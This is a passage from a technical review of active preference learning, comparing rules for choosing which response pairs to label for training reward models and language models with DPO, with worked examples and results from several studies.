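$A$ is the information about the reward, $D$ is the information about the bias, and $C$ is the overlap. With one feature for each, $A = 4$, $D = 4$ and $C = 2$ leave 3 units of information about the reward. If $C$ is 4 instead, the reward and the bias always vary together, and no information about the reward remains. The rule also prioritizes errors in the reward that would change the final model's behavior. Its regret was 19 percent lower than the D-optimal rule's.

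### Precise weights or correct rankings

D-optimal design is meant to estimate every weight precisely, but ranking responses can require less precision. With one feature, a developer who knows that the weight is positive can rank every pair of responses without knowing whether the weight is 1 or 2. Yao Zhao and Kwang-Sung Jun build on this observation in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. They try to identify the response with the higher true reward in every comparison in the pool, using as few labels as possible.

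Suppose one comparison has a predicted margin of $3 \pm 2$ and another has a predicted margin of $0.2 \pm 0.5$. The winner of the first is already clear, but either response could win the second. A rule based only on the uncertainty norm, such as Active Preference Optimization, would still choose the first. D-optimal selection would also choose it here, because its larger uncertainty outweighs its smaller value of $p(1-p)$.

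Zhao and Jun instead choose the comparison with the highest value of

$$D(z) - |\hat\theta^\top z|,$$

where $D(z)$ is the width of the margin's uncertainty on either side, a multiple of the uncertainty norm, and $\hat\theta^\top z$ is the predicted margin. The first comparison scores $2 - 3 = -1$ and the second $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$. A negative score means that the interval no longer includes 0, so the rule moves on to comparisons that are still undecided.

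They prove that the saving can be large. In their example, each of $d$ comparisons tests a different feature, and every weight is 1 except one, which is a small $\epsilon$. Choosing by the uncertainty norm alone spreads labels almost equally across the comparisons, so settling the hardest one takes on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels in total. Their rule needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 features and a small weight of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The example favors their rule because only one comparison is hard and labels on the others don't help with it.

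A second algorithm has a more general guarantee. It works in rounds and removes comparisons from its list as their winners become clear. The number of labels it needs depends mainly on

$$\rho^* = \min_{q} \max_{z} \frac{\|z\|^2_{H(q)^{-1}}}{(\theta^\top z)^2},$$

where $q$ is the share of labels given to each comparison, $H(q)$ is the average information per label under those shares, and $\theta$ holds the true weights. The quantity is large if some comparison has a small true margin that the other comparisons reveal little about. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound on the labels that any reliable method needs. Apart from constants and logarithms, $\rho^*$ exceeds that bound by a factor of at most 1.2 if no true margin is larger than 2, and at most 19 if margins reach 5. Other terms, including one for a warm-up phase, add to the total.

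Their guarantee also requires extra labeling. The statistical bound holds only for comparisons chosen without using their labels, so the algorithm discards the labels it used for selection and requests new ones for the same comparisons at the end.

Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on human labels from Anthropic's data. They trained only a linear layer, in batches of 50 labels, on fixed features from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Averaged over 50 runs, training on comparisons chosen by this rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than training on comparisons chosen at random or by four other active rules. D-optimal selection did well early but then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling, which picks the smallest predicted margins, started slowly and nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun attribute D-optimal selection's slow improvement to its not using the labels it collects.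 However, the version they describe uses those labels to update $p$, so it more likely improves slowly because it keeps requesting labels for comparisons whose winners are already clear.

In another test, the trained reward models picked the best of eight responses to new prompts, and two larger reward models scored the picks. The new rule beat all five others, but its lead over D-optimal selection was smaller than over some of the others, and some confidence intervals included 0. Zhao and Jun didn't train a language model on the results. Reinforcement learning depends on how far apart the rewards are as well as on their order, so a rule that stops once the order is clear could leave out information that matters for reinforcement learning.

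### When the features change

The features of a neural reward model change each time the developer retrains it. If retraining only rotates or stretches the feature space, and the developer recomputes $H$ with the new features, the greedy D-optimal ranking stays the same apart from the effect of the constant $\lambda$. But retraining can also bring together responses that used to be far apart, or separate responses that used to be close. Earlier labels may then cover the new space poorly, even if they were well chosen for the old one.

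The last-layer formula also can't measure how a label might change the earlier layers. Suppose an earlier layer multiplies a response's friendliness by $v$ and the last layer multiplies the result by $u$, so the reward is $uv$ times friendliness. If $v$ is currently 0, the last-layer feature is 0 for every response, and the formula assigns zero value to comparing responses that differ only in friendliness. But if $u$ isn't 0, training on that label would change $v$, and the reward would begin to depend on friendliness.

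Errors in the features can change which selection rule is better. Du and colleagues showed this in a simulation where the features describing the judge's bias came from earlier labels. With few earlier labels, their adjusted rule did worse than a simpler rule that ignored the overlap between reward and bias. The two rules performed about equally when there were as many earlier labels as new ones from the judge, and the adjusted rule did better when there were twice as many.

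Shen and colleagues suspect that last-layer selection works because a language model's representations are already close to linear features, and they list this dependence on good representations as a limitation. Zhao and Jun avoid the problem by keeping the language model fixed, so their results don't cover training that changes the whole network. Liu and colleagues note that researchers haven't fully studied how accurate these approximations are for deep reward models. *ActiveDPO* calls the assumption of a linear reward restrictive. Gradient-based methods replace $z$ with the gradient of the predicted margin with respect to the network's weights. This gradient includes the effect on earlier layers, but it is accurate only for small changes to the current model.

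## Close pairs or clear pairs

Some selection rules send annotators pairs of responses that the model scores about equally. Others select pairs in which one response should win easily. Published experiments support both approaches, and *Differential Information Distribution* (2025), a theoretical paper on DPO, describes the literature as conflicting.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "margin", which can mean the predicted margin or the true one. Before anyone labels a pair, the developer knows only the predicted margin, but the annotator's choice depends on the true margin. A pair can therefore have a small predicted margin and still be clear to people, or the reverse.

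### The case for close pairs

The argument for close pairs has three steps:

1. A label is useful only if the model couldn't have predicted it.
2. Labels are hardest to predict when the predicted margin is near 0.
3. The label budget should therefore go to pairs with small predicted margins.

A predictable label adds little to a reward model, but DPO trains on the text of both responses as well as on the label. A reward model can be certain that one response is better while the language model in training is still equally likely to write either. Training on that pair can change the language model a great deal, even though the label is predictable.

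The conclusion also doesn't account for aleatoric uncertainty. Neither does selection by entropy, which did worse than adding no labels in the test by Du and colleagues.

Another argument for close pairs is that a model's mistakes become subtler as it improves. A model that never writes nonsense learns little from rejecting it, but may still write fluent answers with a harmful detail. *HPS* (2025), short for hard preference sampling, builds this idea into the training loss by concentrating on the rejected response closest to the preferred one, so that training widens the smallest margin. The method reweights labeled responses but doesn't choose which ones to label.

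### The case for clear pairs

The opposing argument starts from the annotator's mistakes:

1. Annotators pick the weaker response more often when the true margin is small.
2. DPO treats every label as correct, so a wrong one makes the better response less likely.
3. A clearly worse response also shows the model what to avoid.
4. The label budget should therefore go to pairs with large predicted margins.

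The DPO loss shows how much the noise matters. At the start of training every implicit margin is 0, and each label moves the model toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one with a strength of one half. If annotators pick the better response with probability $p$, the average movement toward it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = p - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The average movement is 0 at a true margin of 0, because the labels cancel out. It rises to 0.12 at a margin of 0.5, 0.38 at 2 and 0.48 at 4. It can never exceed 0.5, so choosing an extremely clear pair over a clear one gains almost nothing.

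The argument is weakest in its last step, which replaces true margins with predicted ones. Large predicted margins give clean labels only if the predictions are mostly right. If they are, the developer may have little reason to pay an annotator to confirm them.

The argument for close pairs is that their labels improve a reward model more, while the argument for clear pairs is that, once labeled, they train a language model better.

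### Three test cases

When two excellent answers are tied, with a true and a predicted margin of 0, a rule that selects close pairs ranks them first. The label can help a reward model if the answers have different strengths, but it is random if they are alike. In DPO, the label makes one excellent answer less likely for no good reason, so a developer collecting data for DPO should usually skip the pair.

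If a good answer is compared with gibberish, and the true and predicted margins are both 8, the good answer wins more than 99.9 percent of the time. A reward model that already predicts this learns almost nothing from the comparison. A model trained with DPO may not learn much either, even though the label is correct. DPO's implicit margin depends on ratios of probabilities, so cutting the probability of the gibberish from one in a billion to one in two billion raises the margin as much as doubling the probability of the good answer. Training can reduce the loss this way without changing anything a user would see.

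*Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes a related problem: the rejected response can dominate the update because the loss uses logarithms. The probabilities of both responses can then fall, which shifts probability toward text that is not in the training data.

In the last case, the reward model favors response A by 3, but the true margin favors B by 3. A rule that selects close pairs never selects this one, because the model gives A a 95 percent chance of winning, so the mistake goes uncorrected. A rule that selects clear pairs does send it to an annotator, who picks B 95 percent of the time, and that label gives the reward model a strong correction. Asking people about pairs that the model scores as clear is thus one way to find confident mistakes, including those that every member of an ensemble shares.

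None of this works if the reward model supplies the label itself. When it prefers the wrong answer, that answer enters the training data as the preferred one, and a filter that favors large margins will prioritize the pair if the margin is large. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a public dataset in which a reward model preferred an incorrect answer by 6.2, while the language model's implicit reward favored the correct one by 5.5.

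### Learning from two weak answers

If clear pairs have predictable labels, a developer could do without the annotator. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) did this by always pairing a larger model's response with a smaller model's and treating the larger model's as preferred. Their method uses no annotator labels, so it neither selects pairs before labeling nor filters them afterwards.

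Their hypothesis is that preference training can improve a model even if neither response is better than what the model already writes, provided that one of them is better than the other. They first tested it with the number of bold section headings in a response, which is easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started with an average of 5.9:

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
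| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both responses with 3 headings | 6.1 |

Imitation moved the model toward 3 headings, but DPO kept pushing it in the direction of the difference between the responses, far beyond any example, until nearly every word was a heading. This supports the hypothesis but also shows a danger, because DPO may exaggerate any consistent difference between the preferred responses and the others, and in real data that difference could be length or flattery.

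The main experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had instruction training but no preference training. Training on responses from the 3-billion- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 models raised its average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which used responses from much stronger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgments, raised it to 63.0.

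GPT-4o agreed with the size-based labels on 80.5 percent of the pairs. When Geng and colleagues replaced those labels with GPT-4o's own, the average was 62.9, so correcting the apparent mistakes didn't help. This weakens the argument that clear pairs work mainly because their labels are less noisy. The consistent direction of the difference may matter more.

Geng and colleagues then trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the average quality gap grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, and then leveled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the 8-billion-parameter model being trained worse than before. These pairs resemble a tie between two excellent answers. DPO lowered the probability of both responses, and Geng and colleagues suspect this did harm because both were much better than what the trained model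 usually wrote.

They also offer a proof for a simpler case, in which each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions. A model's accuracy depends on the cosine of the angle between its direction and the correct one. Suppose the two teachers have cosines of 0.3 and 0.1. Subtracting the weaker teacher's direction from the stronger one's leaves a component of 0.2 in the correct direction, which helps even a student whose cosine is 0.6. The rest of the difference is error, but with so many dimensions it usually lies almost at right angles to the student's own errors, so a limited amount of training does more good than harm. The argument fails if the teachers' errors line up with the student's, which seems possible for language models trained on similar text.

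*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the preferred responses limits what DPO can achieve, and that worse rejected responses add little once there is enough contrast. Geng and colleagues' results rule out a strict limit, since the Tülu model still gained 2.1 points from training on preferred responses from a model that scored 11.4 points below it. But that gain was smaller than the quality gap alone would predict, so very weak preferred responses do seem to reduce the benefit of training. Once the preferred responses came from a model as good as the one being trained, better ones hardly helped.

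### Selecting for a quality gap before labeling

ActiveUltraFeedback (Melikidze et al., ICML 2026) applies the same idea to active selection. It selects pairs with a large predicted quality gap, but an annotator still decides which response is better, so a wrong prediction doesn't necessarily produce a wrong label.

They propose two selection rules. **Double reverse Thompson sampling** (DRTS) draws a reward for each response at random from between its lower and upper bounds, and takes the response with the highest draw. It then makes new draws and takes the response with the lowest. **DeltaUCB** draws nothing at random. It picks the pair with the highest best-case probability of a win,

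$$\sigma\big(\overline r_j - \underline r_k\big),$$

where $\overline r_j$ is the upper bound on one response's reward and $\underline r_k$ is the lower bound on the other's.

In the earlier example with four responses, double Thompson sampling mostly compared A, which had the highest predicted reward, with the uncertain C. DRTS compares A with D about 83 percent of the time, because D is probably the worst. With bounds of one standard deviation, DeltaUCB scores the pair A and D and the pair C and D equally. With bounds twice as wide, which worked best for DeltaUCB in the DPO experiments, it picks C and D, as infomax does. Once labels have narrowed the uncertainty about C, DeltaUCB switches from exploring to selecting the pair with a reliable gap, A and D.

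The candidate responses came from 30 models in 12 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. To add variety, the system told the model to be helpful, truthful or honest, chosen at random for each response. The 20 heads of the system's ensemble used the frozen representation of Skywork Reward V2, already a strong reward model, so the predicted margins were probably accurate from the start. A project in a new field might not have this advantage.

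The judge was Qwen 3 235B. For each quality it graded, Melikidze and colleagues averaged the scores from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the judge gave each digit. In one of their checks, this removed all ties, whereas having it write a single digit produced ties in 14.7 percent of pairs. They also stopped the judge from reasoning before scoring. With reasoning, it put all the probability on one digit for about 88 percent of the prompts, which hid small differences between responses.

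Each selection rule produced a dataset of about 60,000 comparisons from the UltraFeedback prompts. Melikidze and colleagues used each dataset to train the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO. They tested the trained models on school mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2. The starting model's average across these tests was 0.506 out of 1. They also trained a separate reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2, which measures whether a reward model prefers correct and safe responses.

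| Selection rule | Mean score of chosen responses | Mean score of rejected responses | Gain after DPO | Gain of reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Best of four against a random other | 4.75 | 3.81 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| Best against worst of all 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Qwen 3 32B against 0.6B | 4.55 | 2.92 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| Infomax | 3.67 | 3.16 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
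| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Double Thompson sampling paired excellent responses with each other, so the average gap within a pair was 0.27 points, compared with 2.78 for DRTS. The problem with Infomax was that even its chosen responses were mediocre. It favored small, older models because their quality varied so much that the ensemble was unsure about them.

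The average gain depends heavily on AlpacaEval 2, where scores rose much more than on the other tests. Over the other three benchmarks, the average gains are 0.083 for DRTS, 0.077 for the fixed Qwen pairing, 0.036 for random selection, 0.019 for double Thompson sampling and 0.016 for infomax. The gaps are smaller, but DRTS still gains more than twice as much as random selection.

Repeating the selection with five random seeds gave average gains of 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB. These averages are lower than the figures in the table, which come from favorable runs. The standard deviation between runs was only 0.006, so the lead over random selection with DPO is not due to the choice of seed.

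The size of the gap doesn't fully explain the results. Random pairs have an average gap of 0.96, well past the point at which Geng and colleagues found that gains level off, yet random pairs produced far smaller gains than the fixed Qwen pairing, which has a gap of 1.63. The two studies used different judges and measured the gap differently. The judge in ActiveUltraFeedback orders each pair, so the gaps are never negative, while Geng and colleagues' average includes negative gaps from pairs in which the smaller model did better. Random pairs also combine many kinds of difference, whereas a fixed pairing repeats the same one.

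### What the reward models needed

The fixed Qwen pairing gave the best results with DPO but by far the worst reward model. Random selection produced a reward model that did nearly three times as well, and infomax did slightly better still. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the difference to diversity. When only two models write all the responses, a reward model can lower its loss by learning to recognize the larger model's style, which is little help in judging responses from other sources.

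The evidence that selecting for a gap improves reward models is much weaker than the evidence for DPO. DRTS and DeltaUCB scored higher than random selection in the reward-model column, but their five-seed averages were +0.277 and +0.282, almost the same as the +0.278 from the single random run. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as insignificant on this benchmark. They tuned the selection rules separately for DPO and for reward models, which may explain part of the drop.

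### Other algorithms and other candidates

The advantage also shrinks when the training algorithm changes. Melikidze and colleagues trained on the same comparisons with IPO and SimPO instead of DPO. IPO is designed to raise the win rate against a fixed model. SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token as its implicit reward.

| Selection rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
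|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| Qwen 3 32B against 0.6B | +0.137 | +0.098 | +0.145 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.128 | +0.103 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |

Random selection with IPO produced about as much gain as DRTS with DPO, and random selection with SimPO produced more. A developer using DPO could therefore get much of the benefit of DRTS by switching algorithms and still choosing comparisons at random. With SimPO, DRTS leads random selection by 0.015, which equals the standard deviation between repeated SimPO runs. Infomax's large loss with IPO comes mostly from mathematics, where the trained model solved almost no problems.

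Good results also required weak candidates. When Melikidze and colleagues limited DRTS to responses from the 15 largest models, the gain after DPO fell from 0.112 to 0.017. With only the 15 smallest it was 0.073, and with the five largest and five smallest it was 0.090. If every candidate is good, there is no wide gap in quality to select for. The same problem could affect developers who draw all their candidates from one capable model, but this test doesn't cover that case.

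### Why double Thompson sampling won in 2024 and lost in 2026

Double Thompson sampling was the best rule in the 2024 experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues, but in ActiveUltraFeedback it did worse than random selection, both for DPO and for training reward models. The two studies trained different things on the comparisons and tested them in different ways.

The 2024 experiment trained only a reward model and tested it by best-of-100 sampling from an unchanged Gemini Nano. For this, the reward model must distinguish very good responses from slightly better ones, and comparisons between likely winners train it to do this. The experiment did not train the language model to avoid the losing responses, so it did no harm to use losers that were also good.

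DPO trains directly on the losing response, making it less likely. When double Thompson sampling pairs two responses with scores of 4.86 and 4.58, the one DPO makes less likely may still be better than anything the model in training would write. The small gap between the scores also leaves little to learn from. Comparisons that are good for ranking the top responses can therefore be poor training examples.

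Double Thompson sampling also produced a worse reward model than random selection in 2026, but the cause there was probably the test. RewardBench 2 includes factual errors, unsafe answers and failures to follow instructions, so a reward model has to recognize many kinds of bad response. A dataset of comparisons between excellent responses contains few of them. In the 2024 test, the reward model only had to rank responses from the same source as its training data.

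The candidate sets also differed. The best of 100 samples from a single small model still leaves room for improvement, and finding it takes some exploration. With 30 models, responses from several of the large ones nearly always score close to the judge's maximum. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. A direct test would train one reward model on each dataset and evaluate both models on best-of-100 selection and RewardBench 2.

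### Filtering labeled pairs by margin

Much of the evidence for clear pairs comes from filtering comparisons that already have labels. Such a filter can check whether the reward model agrees with the annotator, which is impossible when pairs are selected before labeling.

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, start from a theoretical argument about noise. Suppose the true margin is 2, but the annotator's choice depends on that margin plus an error that is equally likely to be 1.5 or −1.5. The better response then wins about 80 percent of the time, and a reward model trained on these labels estimates a margin of about 1.4. Deng and colleagues call this shrinkage. If the developer keeps only pairs with large measured margins, the errors in those measurements tend to be positive, which pushes the estimates back up. The two effects may not cancel exactly.

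To test this, they took datasets with existing labels and measured the margin between the chosen and the rejected response with a separate reward model. A negative margin means that the reward model preferred the response that the annotator had rejected. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on 2,000 comparisons at a time, with GPT-4 as the judge of the results:

| Comparisons used for training | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogues | UltraFeedback |
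|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50% | 84.25% | 82.86% |
| Largest positive margins | 66.25% | 82.25% | 91.18% |
| Margins near 0 | 42.00% | 76.50% | 73.29% |
| Most negative margins | 22.00% | 69.75% | 25.84% |
| Both kinds of margin combined | 83.25% | 90.25% | 91.68% |
| All comparisons | 36.75% | 92.00% | 80.99% |

Pairs with margins near 0 did worse than random pairs on all three datasets, which supports the case against close pairs. But pairs with large positive margins also did slightly worse than random pairs on the Anthropic dialogues. Deng and colleagues suggest that this was because the reward model was inaccurate on that kind of conversation.

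The rows for positive and negative margins show why a filter's success doesn't carry over to selection before labeling. In both groups, the reward model scores one response much higher than the other, so a developer can't tell the groups apart until the annotator has chosen. Selecting pairs with large predicted margins will therefore yield both kinds. Part of the filter's advantage comes from discarding labels that contradict the reward model's prediction, which a developer can't do before collecting them. Discarding these labels is also a mistake whenever the annotator was right and the reward model wrong.

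Deng and colleagues' own method, BeeS, guards against errors by combining the separate reward model with the implicit rewards of a small model trained by DPO on 2,000 comparisons. It converts each margin $m_i$ into a probability $p_i$ that the label is right and then computes

$$P = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1-p_i)}.$$

Two probabilities of 0.9 combine to 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.2 combine to 0.69. A pair therefore ranks high only if both sources support the label. BeeS did well on all three datasets, but neither kind of margin did when used alone.

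Close pairs did better in another experiment, in which Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 6,000 UltraFeedback comparisons whose two responses had nearly equal scores on a measure of semantic overlap. The trained model won 28.2 percent of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length. Training on the comparisons with the largest reward margins gave 26.3 percent, and training on random ones gave 22.7 percent. When they started from the base version of Llama-3-8B, the large margins did better, with 16.6 percent against 13.9 percent for the close pairs. One possible reason is that a model that already answers well has more to learn from small differences, but two training runs are not enough to establish this.

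Huang and colleagues also filter after labeling, in their case with a reward model as the annotator. They noticed that earlier work recommends large reward-model margins but small implicit margins, and that the two recommendations often conflict for the same pair. Their score subtracts one from the other:

$$M_{AP} = |\text{reward-model margin}| - |\text{implicit margin}|.$$

The measure is highest when the reward model scores one response clearly above the other but the language model doesn't yet distinguish them. By this measure, a pair is useful for training because it is clear for one model and close for the other.

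Huang and colleagues trained two models on the 40 percent of comparisons with the highest scores. The models beat versions trained on a random 40 percent by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard. Huang and colleagues computed the implicit margins with SimPO's formula because DPO's margins are all 0 before training.

The absolute values in the score prevent the wrong label in the earlier example from ranking near the top. In that example, the reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 higher than the other answer, while the language model scored it 5.5 lower. The difference would be 11.7 without absolute values but is 0.7 with them, below the dataset's average of 1.3. GPT-4 also agreed with more of the labels in comparisons selected with absolute values than in those selected without them.

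But the score would be the same if the reward model had been right and the language model wrong. The filter would then drop a badly needed correction, because any strong disagreement between the models counts as a sign of a bad label. A developer who selects pairs before labeling can send such a pair to an annotator to find out which model is right.

### How bad the rejected response should be

The gibberish example suggests that the rejected response can be too bad to be useful. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested this with candidates from a single model. They generated 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and scored them with a reward model. They kept seven from each set: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the average reward and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven responses give 21 possible pairs,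 and they trained four models on each kind of pair.

In most cases, the pair that worked best had a chosen response two standard deviations above the average and a rejected response two below. With this pair, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2 percent on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points more than with the usual pairing of the best and worst responses, which are further apart. When the rejected response was one standard deviation above the average, the win rate was only 34.6 percent.

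If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the worst of 200 responses lies about 2.7 standard deviations below the average. Pairing it with the best response gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. A very poor response may be so easy to recognize that the model learns little beyond avoiding its particular flaws. Generating more candidates aggravates the problem because the worst response becomes even poorer. They instead use the worst of only five samples as the rejected response and the best of all the candidates as the chosen one.

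*Differential Information Distribution* approaches the question mathematically. It assumes that the chosen responses come from the reference model and asks where the rejected ones should come from if DPO is to arrive at a given target model $\pi^*$. The condition it derives amounts to

$$\pi_l(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

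With $\beta$ at 0.1, a response that the target model writes 100 times as often as the reference model does would be about 63 percent as common among the rejected responses as in ordinary samples. The ideal rejected responses are therefore only slightly worse than what the reference model usually writes. This contrast is much weaker than the one that worked best for Xiao and colleagues. However, the condition describes the desired end result of training, and a developer with a small label budget also needs each comparison to change the model by a useful amount.

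Xiao and colleagues choose their pairs only after the reward model has scored every candidate, which would be far too expensive with human annotators. DRTS comes closer to an affordable version because it predicts which response is poor, though the one it picks is usually a little better than the worst. In ActiveUltraFeedback, its rejected responses scored 1.97 on average, compared with 1.61 when the judge picked the worst of all 30. DRTS gained slightly more than pairing the best with the worst in the main comparison, but their averages over five seeds were practically the same, at 0.114 and 0.111.

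## Using DPO's implicit reward to choose comparisons

DPO's implicit margin takes little computation to use as an acquisition function because it needs no separate reward model, but researchers disagree about which margins to prioritize for labeling. Muldrew and colleagues send annotators the comparisons with the largest margins, while *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* proposes requesting labels only when the margin is small.

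### Active Preference Learning

The full version of the method by Muldrew and colleagues, Active Preference Learning (APL), filters the prompts before it ranks any pairs. In their experiment on summarizing Reddit posts, each round went as follows:

1. Draw 8,192 posts at random.
2. Have the current model write eight summaries of each post, and estimate its entropy from their average log-probability.
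3. Keep the 2,048 posts with the highest entropy, and generate a pair of summaries for each.
4. Compute the absolute implicit margin of every pair, and send the 128 pairs with the largest to the annotator.
5. Retrain from the original weights on all the labels so far.

Entropy, one of several possible scores for prompts, is high when the model spreads its probability over many different summaries. Muldrew and colleagues expected the implicit reward to be wrong more often on high-entropy posts. The filter takes a lot of compute because it requires about 65,000 summaries per round before the method chooses any pairs. They also tested a simpler version that skips the filter and ranks pairs from randomly drawn prompts by implicit margin alone.

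### Why confident mistakes move the model most

The case for large implicit margins comes from the gradient of the DPO loss. For one comparison, training changes the model's weights in the direction

$$\beta\, w\,\nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad w = \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big).$$

The gradient of the log-ratio is the direction that makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The factor $w$ sets the strength of the change. It equals the probability that the model had given to the rejected response winning, so it depends on whether the annotator agrees with the model:

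| Absolute implicit margin | Model's confidence | $w$ if the annotator agrees | $w$ if the annotator disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.98 |

At an implicit margin of 4, a label that contradicts the model has over 50 times the weight of one that confirms it. Nobody knows before labeling which it will be. If the model is wrong about a fraction $e$ of the pairs with implicit margin $m$, their average weight is

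$$e\,\sigma(m) + (1-e)\,\sigma(-m).$$

At an implicit margin of 2, the average weight is 0.20 if the model is wrong 10 percent of the time and 0.42 if it is wrong 40 percent of the time. The average reaches 0.5, the weight of a tie, only when the model is wrong half the time. Muldrew and colleagues therefore base their argument on early training, when the implicit reward still makes many mistakes.

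Pairs with large implicit margins can have another advantage over ties. Two nearly identical responses have an implicit margin close to 0, and their gradients almost cancel, so the label changes the model little even with a weight of 0.5.

Retraining from the original weights complicates the argument because each restart resets every implicit margin to 0 and every comparison's weight to 0.5. An earlier mistake then gains extra weight only if training on the other comparisons leads the model back to the same wrong preference. Muldrew and colleagues also tried a version without restarts, which took one gradient step on each new batch. In that version, selection by implicit margin also clearly beat random selection on film reviews, with three random seeds.

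They then checked whether their rule found confident mistakes by comparing the model's predicted preferences with the annotator's choices. Randomly chosen pairs were spread fairly evenly from confidently wrong to confidently right. Ranking by implicit margin selected many confidently wrong pairs, as intended. But the rule doesn't distinguish these from confidently right pairs, so some labels only confirm what the model has already learned.

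### Results on small models

The experiments used a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters for film reviews and a Pythia model with 805 million for summaries. GPT-4, which supplied the labels, also judged the results, comparing the reviews with the original model's and the summaries with ones written by people. These are the average win rates over nine random seeds:

| Task and number of labels | Random | Entropy | Implicit margin | Both |
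|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Film reviews, 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews, 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Film reviews, 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries, 128 | 51% | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Summaries, 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries, 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries, 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

The clearest gain from selecting by implicit margin was on film reviews at 256 labels, where it led random selection by 6 points, over six times the standard error of the difference. Random selection would have needed roughly 450 labels to reach the same 82 percent win rate. The lead then shrank to 3 points and later to 2. This is consistent with the model making fewer confident mistakes, but win rates near 90 percent also leave less room for a difference. On summaries, a harder task on which the model improved slowly,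 the lead grew to 4 points by 512 labels.

Selecting by entropy alone did about as well as selecting at random on film reviews. Adding entropy to the implicit margin helped on reviews at the larger label counts, but did not help consistently on summaries. Muldrew and colleagues therefore recommend using the implicit margin alone, which avoids the computation needed to estimate entropy.

### Asking only about small implicit margins

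The method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, called ADPO, doesn't rank comparisons. It applies a threshold $\gamma$ to each one as it arrives:

- If the absolute implicit margin is at most $\gamma$, an annotator labels the comparison.
- If it is larger, the model labels the comparison itself, treating the response with the higher implicit reward as preferred.

Training then takes one gradient step on the whole batch. In the main experiment $\gamma$ was 1.3, so the method sent a pair to the annotator unless the model gave one response more than a 79 percent chance of winning. The 2024 preprint of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* reverses the inequality in its formula, which would send the confident cases to the annotator. The surrounding text describes the rule correctly, and the 2025 journal version fixes the formula.

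Every implicit margin starts at 0, so nearly all comparisons go to the annotator at first. In the first 50 training steps, the model labeled only 24 comparisons itself. After 950 steps, it had labeled 43,904.

The theory behind ADPO uses a different criterion for requesting labels. For rewards that are a weighted sum of known features, the paper analyzes an algorithm that requests a label only when a comparison's uncertainty norm exceeds a threshold. It proves that the number of requests stays below a limit that grows as $d^2/\Delta^2$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\Delta$ is the smallest reward gap between a best response and a worse one. The uncertainty norm shrinks as labels accumulate, but a small implicit margin may mean that the two responses are about equally good. The paper acknowledges that its proof therefore doesn't cover ADPO.

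Self-assigned labels can also reinforce the model's mistakes. A model's own label always agrees with its current preference, so with a threshold of 1.3, the label has a weight of at most 0.21 under the DPO loss. Each such label pushes the model slightly further in the direction it already favors. If the model is confidently wrong about a pair, ADPO trains on the wrong label instead of getting one from an annotator.

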